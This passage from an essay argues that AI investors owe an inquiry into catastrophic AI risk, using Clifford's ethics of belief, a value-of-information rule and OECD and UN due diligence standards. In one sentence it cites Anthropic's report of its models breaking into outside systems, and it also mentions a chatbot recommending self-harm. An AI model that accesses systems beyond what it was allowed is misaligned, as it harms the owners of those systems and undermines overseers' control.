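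Critics mostly attack the general rule Clifford drew from the story, that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He applied this rule even to villagers talking in an alehouse. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, the essay drew sharp criticism from the poet Matthew Arnold and, twenty years later, a reply from the American philosopher William James. James argued that when a choice is momentous, unavoidable, and impossible to settle by evidence, people may follow their hopes, because waiting for proof is also a choice and may mean missing something true and valuable.

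An investor could borrow James's argument, since evidence can't settle how dangerous AI is and staying out has downsides too. But James was mainly defending religious faith, where believers take the risk themselves. The shipowner wasn't entitled to trust in Providence on an emigrant's behalf, even if she might have been entitled to do so herself.

Others dispute the verdict on the owner whose ship arrives safely. Most people would blame him more if the ship sank, and philosophers still argue about whether they should. This dispute matters little for investors if the wrong is exposing people to an unjustified risk, because a safe arrival doesn't undo the exposure.

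Clifford considers the objection that the shipowner was at fault for his action, not his belief, since he could have felt certain and still had the ship examined. He agrees up to a point, but adds that someone who already holds a belief, or wants to, can't investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. A fund has this problem if it commissions a safety review after its partners have agreed to invest.

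Clifford also imagines a busy man who says he has no time for the study that would make him a competent judge. "Then he should have no time to believe", Clifford replies. A busy partner at a fund can take this advice and form no view about whether AI is safe. But the partner still has to decide whether to invest, and Clifford doesn't say here how long to look first.

### A rule for when to stop

Decision theorists treat information as something worth buying only if it might change what you do. A simple version of their approach gives a rule for inquiry. Take the next step as long as

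*q* × *D* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the step will change the decision, *D* is the harm that the changed decision would avert, and *c* is what the step costs, including delay.

Suppose a fund is about to invest $50 million in an AI company. A technical review would cost $200,000, and the partners think there is a 2% chance that it would lead them to insist on different terms, such as letting outside experts test each model before release. The review is worth paying for if *D*, the value of getting those terms, is more than $200,000 / 0.02, or $10 million.

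One contract clause could prevent that much expected harm by making a catastrophe slightly less likely. A catastrophe far short of extinction could cost $10 trillion, less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. If the new terms reduced its probability by one in a million, they would prevent $10 million of expected harm.

The rule applies to each step separately, so an investor can do the cheap things first. The costs and chances in this table are invented:

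| Next step | Cost | Chance it changes the decision | Worth taking if *D* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the best arguments on both sides | $5,000 | 5% | $100,000 |
| Interview ten current and former researchers | $45,000 | 3% | $1.5 million |
| Commission a technical review | $200,000 | 2% | $10 million |
| Repeat the company's safety tests | $5 million | 1% | $500 million |

An investor who stops before the last row may have done enough, but it is very hard to justify stopping before the first.

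The weakest part of the rule is *q*, because the investor has to guess it before looking. Irene left her colleague's letter unopened because she expected it to waste her evening, so in effect she guessed that *q* was close to zero. The dictator experiments showed that people who stand to gain from a doubt often avoid free information that might remove it, and they will probably guess *q* too low as well. It would be better for someone with no stake in the deal to estimate *q*. A fund can also check its own record. If it has reviewed fifty companies for safety and never changed a deal as a result, either its reviews are nearly useless or its partners ignore them.

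### Whose losses count

An investor who counts only private losses will inquire far too little. Suppose the new terms again make the $10 trillion catastrophe less likely by one in a million. The fund has $50 million at stake, so the terms save it an expected $50. With a 2% chance that the review changes anything, the review is worth $1 to the fund and $200,000 to everyone else.

Funds still pay for reviews, because they can lose money in ordinary ways, such as a lawsuit against the company. *Responsible business conduct for institutional investors* (2017), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains that "due diligence" has two meanings. Investors usually mean the legal and financial checks they make before a deal. A fund can do these well without ever attempting due diligence in the OECD's sense, which is finding out what harm a company may do to other people,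 trying to prevent it, and continuing to do both for as long as the investment lasts.

*D* also shrinks if other people would supply the money anyway. Suppose the review might lead the fund to refuse, and there is a 90% chance that another investor would then put in the same amount on the same terms. On average, refusing would avert only a tenth of the harm it would avert if nobody else would invest. The $200,000 review is therefore worth making only if that harm exceeds $100 million. This is a serious consideration for the best-known AI companies, whose funding rounds attract far more money than they need.

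The argument that another investor would fund the company anyway has limits. A replacement may take months to find or pay a lower price, and a company looking for its first backer may not find one. If every investor expects to be replaced, they may all skip the review, even if a joint refusal would have worked. If ten funds split the cost of a review, each pays $20,000, and ten funds that ask for the same terms are much harder to replace than one. The OECD encourages investors to work together in this way, as far as competition law allows.

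The OECD also holds that an investor's influence should affect what they do about a danger, but not whether they look for one. Under the rule above, an investor with no influence has no reason to look, because nothing they find will avert harm. That seems right for someone who owns three shares. The OECD's position is the better policy for professional investors, because they can't tell how much influence they have until they know what to ask for, and they have an incentive to conclude that they have none.

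### Contributing to a harm and being linked to it

The most widely used standard on what businesses owe to outsiders is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The OECD has aligned its own guidelines for multinational companies with them. Both sets of standards are voluntary, and both sort a business's involvement in harm into three kinds:

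| Involvement | What it means | What the business should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causing | Its own conduct does the harm | Stop, prevent further harm and repair the damage |
| Contributing | It substantially helps, enables or encourages someone else to do the harm | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and repair its share |
| Directly linked | Someone it does business with does the harm, in a way connected to its operations, products or services | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

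The line between the second and third rows matters most to investors, because only contributors have to help repair the damage. In its 2017 paper, the OECD puts nearly all minority shareholders in the third row. It thinks a minority shareholder might contribute to harm if it took a larger stake and pushed the managers towards harmful conduct.

That is lenient, and it makes good sense for people who buy listed shares from other shareholders, but it fits a private funding round less well. A fund that pays for a large part of a training run plausibly enables it, even if the fund never tells the managers what to do. The OECD focuses mainly on control here, while Lepora and Goodin's formula gives weight to how essential the help was, so the first backers of a young company rank high on it.

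An investor can also move from one row to another. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, advised the campaign group BankTrack in 2017 that the categories form a continuum. A business's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, how well it tried to prevent the harm, and whether it could or should have known about it. The last factor is close to Lepora and Goodin's condition for blaming an accomplice.

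The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) uses two examples to show when a seller contributes to harm caused by a customer. In the first, a company sells software that monitors workers' emails and moods to an employer with a record of unlawful union busting, and the employer uses it to identify and sack organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the product was likely to be misused and lacked safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely. In the second, the company sells the same software to a university for a productivity study, and the university secretly monitors its own staff with it. The seller doesn't contribute to that harm, because nobody had reason to expect the misuse.

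In the other example, a firm building a system to detect skin cancer buys labelled photographs from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from looking at graphic images all day. At first the firm is only linked to this harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm.

An AI investor who keeps buying is in much the same position. Suppose a fund joins one round after reasonable checks, then learns that the company has been releasing models before finishing its own safety tests. The fund was linked to any danger those releases created. If it invests in the next round without raising the matter, its claim to be only linked is much weaker, because it now knows about the practice it is funding.

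### What the OECD asks of AI investors

The 2026 guidance is explicitly for investors as well as AI companies. The OECD lists venture funds and other providers of capital among the suppliers of AI "inputs", alongside chip makers and data providers. It notes that venture investment in AI grew from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, and that early investors often have real influence because they help a young company decide what to become.

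The OECD ranks risks by likelihood and severity, judging severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone could put it right. When one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but mild, a developer should be able to show that it is monitoring both, so nobody can dismiss a catastrophe just because it is improbable. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be on all three measures, although the OECD's own examples are much smaller, such as data centres that drain local water supplies and a chatbot that recommends self-harm.

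In its 2017 paper, the OECD tells investors to make credible attempts to check whether reports of severe danger are genuine. That is a useful standard for a warning like Evan Hubinger's. An investor doesn't have to accept his estimate of more than 10%, but should try to find out what he bases it on.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, calls the AI guidance useful but is disappointed that the final text leaves out many of the risks to people and the environment. Because the guidance is voluntary, investors who ignore it break no law.

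### What venture funds check

Amnesty International has twice tried to find out whether venture funds check for harm to other people. *Risky Business* (2021) covered the 50 largest venture firms and three start-up accelerators, which train and fund very young companies. Researchers read the firms' websites and wrote to all 53.

Only one firm, Atomico, had checks that might have met the UN standard. Eight others said they did some checks on human rights or on environmental and social issues, but gave too little detail for Amnesty to judge those checks. The researchers found no evidence of any human rights checks at the remaining 44, or 83% of the total.

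In 2023 Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, repeated the exercise for generative AI. The resulting report, *Silicon Shadows*, covers two accelerators and the ten largest venture firms that had invested in generative AI, including Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund. Three of the 12 had publicly committed to considering responsible technology when they invest. One explicitly mentioned human rights, and one said it checked for human rights problems before investing.

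These numbers probably understate what the firms do. Some firms may check without saying so publicly, and a fund's lawyers have little to gain from answering a campaign group. Only six firms replied in 2021, and none did in 2023, even when Amnesty sent them its findings for comment. The studies also concern harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so a firm that failed Amnesty's test could still have thought hard about extinction. That seems unlikely, though, because a firm with no process for checking whether a product harms people probably has none for assessing extinction risk.

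Some investors reject such checks on principle. The 2023 study quotes Marc Andreessen listing "risk management", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names for a long campaign against technology. That view gives him a reason not to inquire, but an investor who thinks inquiry is an attack on progress can't also claim that he looked into the risks and found the evidence unclear.

The picture had changed a little by 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports a survey of 56 venture investors that Reframe Venture, a group promoting responsible venture investing, and its partners conducted between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these investors, 73% thought companies with more responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good, and fewer than half included responsible AI in their due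 diligence, according to the trade body UK Private Capital (2026).

The 56 investors were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues, so the share of all venture investors who make such checks may well be lower. Their main reason for caring was financial, and an investor with that motive will stop checking once the risks to the investment are covered, even though the risks to other people extend much further.

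Funds can no longer claim to lack guidance on AI due diligence. Reframe Venture and its partners released a due diligence toolkit for responsible AI in December 2025, and the OECD published its guidance within weeks.

### What to ask a frontier AI company

The OECD suggests that investors ask a high-risk AI company which standards it has promised to follow, which dangers it has found and how it ranked them, what it has done about them and on what timeline, and how it knows whether that worked. If the company won't answer, investors can turn to academic studies, safety ratings and reports by non-profits while they keep asking.

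The first is the company's safety policy, including the old versions. Comparing them shows which promises the company has dropped. The investor should also ask whether managers can change the policy without the board's agreement. In its April 2025 policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint may achieve little if others show none. But an investor relying on those requirements should know that a competitor's carelessness could lead OpenAI to drop them.

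"Independently tested" can describe very different evaluations, so an investor needs to know whether the outside testers had the model the company released or an earlier one, how long they had, whether they could switch off the safeguards to see what the model could do without them, and whether they could publish their findings without the company's permission. A good result from three days of testing an early version is weak evidence about the released model.

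A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so a long list in its reports is not necessarily a bad sign. Anthropic's account of its models breaking into outside systems, for example, is partly evidence that somebody was checking. An empty list from a company that runs thousands of AI agents is more worrying. The investor should find out who discovered each incident, how long that took and what the company changed afterwards.

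Staff who disagree with the company can tell an investor things its documents leave out. The investor should choose whom to speak to, including people who have left, and ask whether anything they signed prevents them from answering. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Former staff may hold grudges and current staff usually own shares, so the investor should give more weight to their reasons than to their tone.

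Finally, an investor should find out whether the board could stop a release. It should ask who appoints the directors, whether they see the test results before a launch, and whether they have ever delayed one. Formal power isn't enough. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. A fund that wants the board to be a safeguard should therefore ask what it would do if the directors held back a profitable model.

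### How much each kind of investor owes

The same rule justifies very different amounts of inquiry for different investors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand, for an expected harm of $10 billion. If each buyer's share of the harm matches their share of the money, a fund that put in $500 million accounts for about $61 million, and somebody who bought ten shares accounts for about $100. If inquiry has a 2% chance of changing the decision, the fund should be willing to spend up to about $1.2 million on it, and the small buyer about $2. Even if there is a 90% chance that someone else would have bought the shares, the fund's figure is about $120,000.

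Two dollars' worth of a saver's time is a few minutes, enough to read a news story about the sale. It would be absurd to expect more.

| Investor | What they can find out or demand | A reasonable inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company with a large stake | Technical details, advance notice of decisions, daily contact with staff | All five subjects, again before each major release |
| Fund leading a private round | Whatever it can negotiate | All five subjects before signing, with the important answers written into the contract |
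| Lender | Much more before the loan than after it | The safety policy and incident record, with conditions in the loan |
| Pension fund or university investing through a venture fund | How the fund manager works | Whether the manager made a serious review, and what it found |
| Manager of an index fund | Public documents and votes, where the shares carry them | A search for severe risks, shared with the index provider |
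| Individual buyer | Prospectus and news | A few minutes to an hour |

Several of these rows follow the OECD's 2017 advice, which suggests that pension funds and others who invest through a private fund look at how the manager handles such risks before they commit money. Lenders can write conditions into a loan, but they have little say over the borrower's daily operations once they have paid it out. Index fund managers can raise the problem with the company that compiles the index. Nobody has to repeat checks that someone else in the chain has made, as long as they have seen the results and have reason to trust them.

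Permission to rely on other investors' checks is easy to abuse. A university can assume that its venture fund checked, the venture fund can assume that the lead investor checked, and the lead investor may have relied on the company's own summary. The OECD leaves each investor to judge the quality of the others' work. Asking "Whom did you speak to?" will usually reveal whether anyone checked.

An investor with thousands of holdings can't examine them all, and the OECD tells such investors to begin where the possible harm is most severe. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so a large asset manager could examine all of them for less than it spends on routine matters.

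### If the experts can't settle it

A defender of the excuse can object that this effort is pointless. If specialists have argued about the chance of catastrophe for years without agreeing, a fund manager won't settle the question in two months.

Investors have good reason not to spend two months on the general question of AI risk. The concerned experts and sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent eight weeks on it, and their median estimates hardly moved. The chance that another month of reading changes the decision must be small for an investor who already knows the main arguments, but it is much larger for one who has never read them.

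But the five subjects above are about the company, and the experts' disagreement doesn't affect most of them. Whether evaluators had three days or three months, for example, is a matter of record. The answers also affect the risk estimate. The investor in the previous section saw a 30% chance that the company's safeguards were inadequate, and so put the overall risk at 3%. If this investor learns that the company has twice released a model before finishing its own tests, and raises the 30% to 60%, the overall risk doubles to 6%. If the right threshold is 5%, the new estimate changes the verdict, even though the investor hasn't decided whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right.

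The objection does succeed in some cases. An investor whose threshold is 25% won't reach it whatever the company's records show, and one whose threshold is 0.01% will exceed it after a morning's reading. Neither needs a technical review to decide whether to invest, though both owe some defence of such extreme thresholds.

Clifford allows people to act on probabilities when the evidence is too thin for belief, partly because they get better evidence by acting and watching the results. An investor might say that building AI is the only way to learn whether it is safe. Engineers learned to build bridges in much this way, but the method works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. Investors who make this argument could pay in instalments, releasing each one only after the company passes safety tests that both sides agreed on in advance. Venture funds already release money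 in stages to companies that meet sales targets.

### If the fund would have invested anyway

The opposite objection is that a review is a waste of money if nothing the fund could learn would make it walk away or ask for different terms, because *q* is then zero. The review may also do harm by giving the fund a thick file that looks like evidence of care, like the lawyer's letter obtained by Pentalpha, the company that copied the deep fryer.

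This objection seems correct, so before the review begins, the partners should write down which findings would make them refuse and which would make them ask for changes. If they can't think of any, they should admit that they have already decided. Writing the list early also addresses Clifford's worry about people who investigate what they already believe, because a finding is harder to explain away if you named it in advance.

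Investors can also respond usefully without refusing to fund a company. The OECD treats ending a relationship as a last resort, and prefers investors to stay and press for improvements where these are realistic. Milder steps it lists include private talks, joint letters, shareholder resolutions and votes against directors. There is some evidence that pressure works. From 2022 a coalition of investors approached 44 technology companies that had published no principles for their use of AI, and by 2023 this had helped to push 14 more companies into announcing them. But publishing principles is about the easiest thing a company can do to satisfy its shareholders.

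Pressing for improvement is also harder at a company where even a 13% shareholder has no vote on general matters. An investor there has the most influence just before paying, while the company still wants the money. Advice to stay engaged therefore suits existing shareholders much better than prospective ones.

A fund that turns down a deal loses the chance to argue from the inside. But a fund known for always saying yes has little chance to argue either, because founders know they will get the money whatever they answer. A fund doesn't have to refuse often, since the 2% in the example is only one changed deal in fifty.
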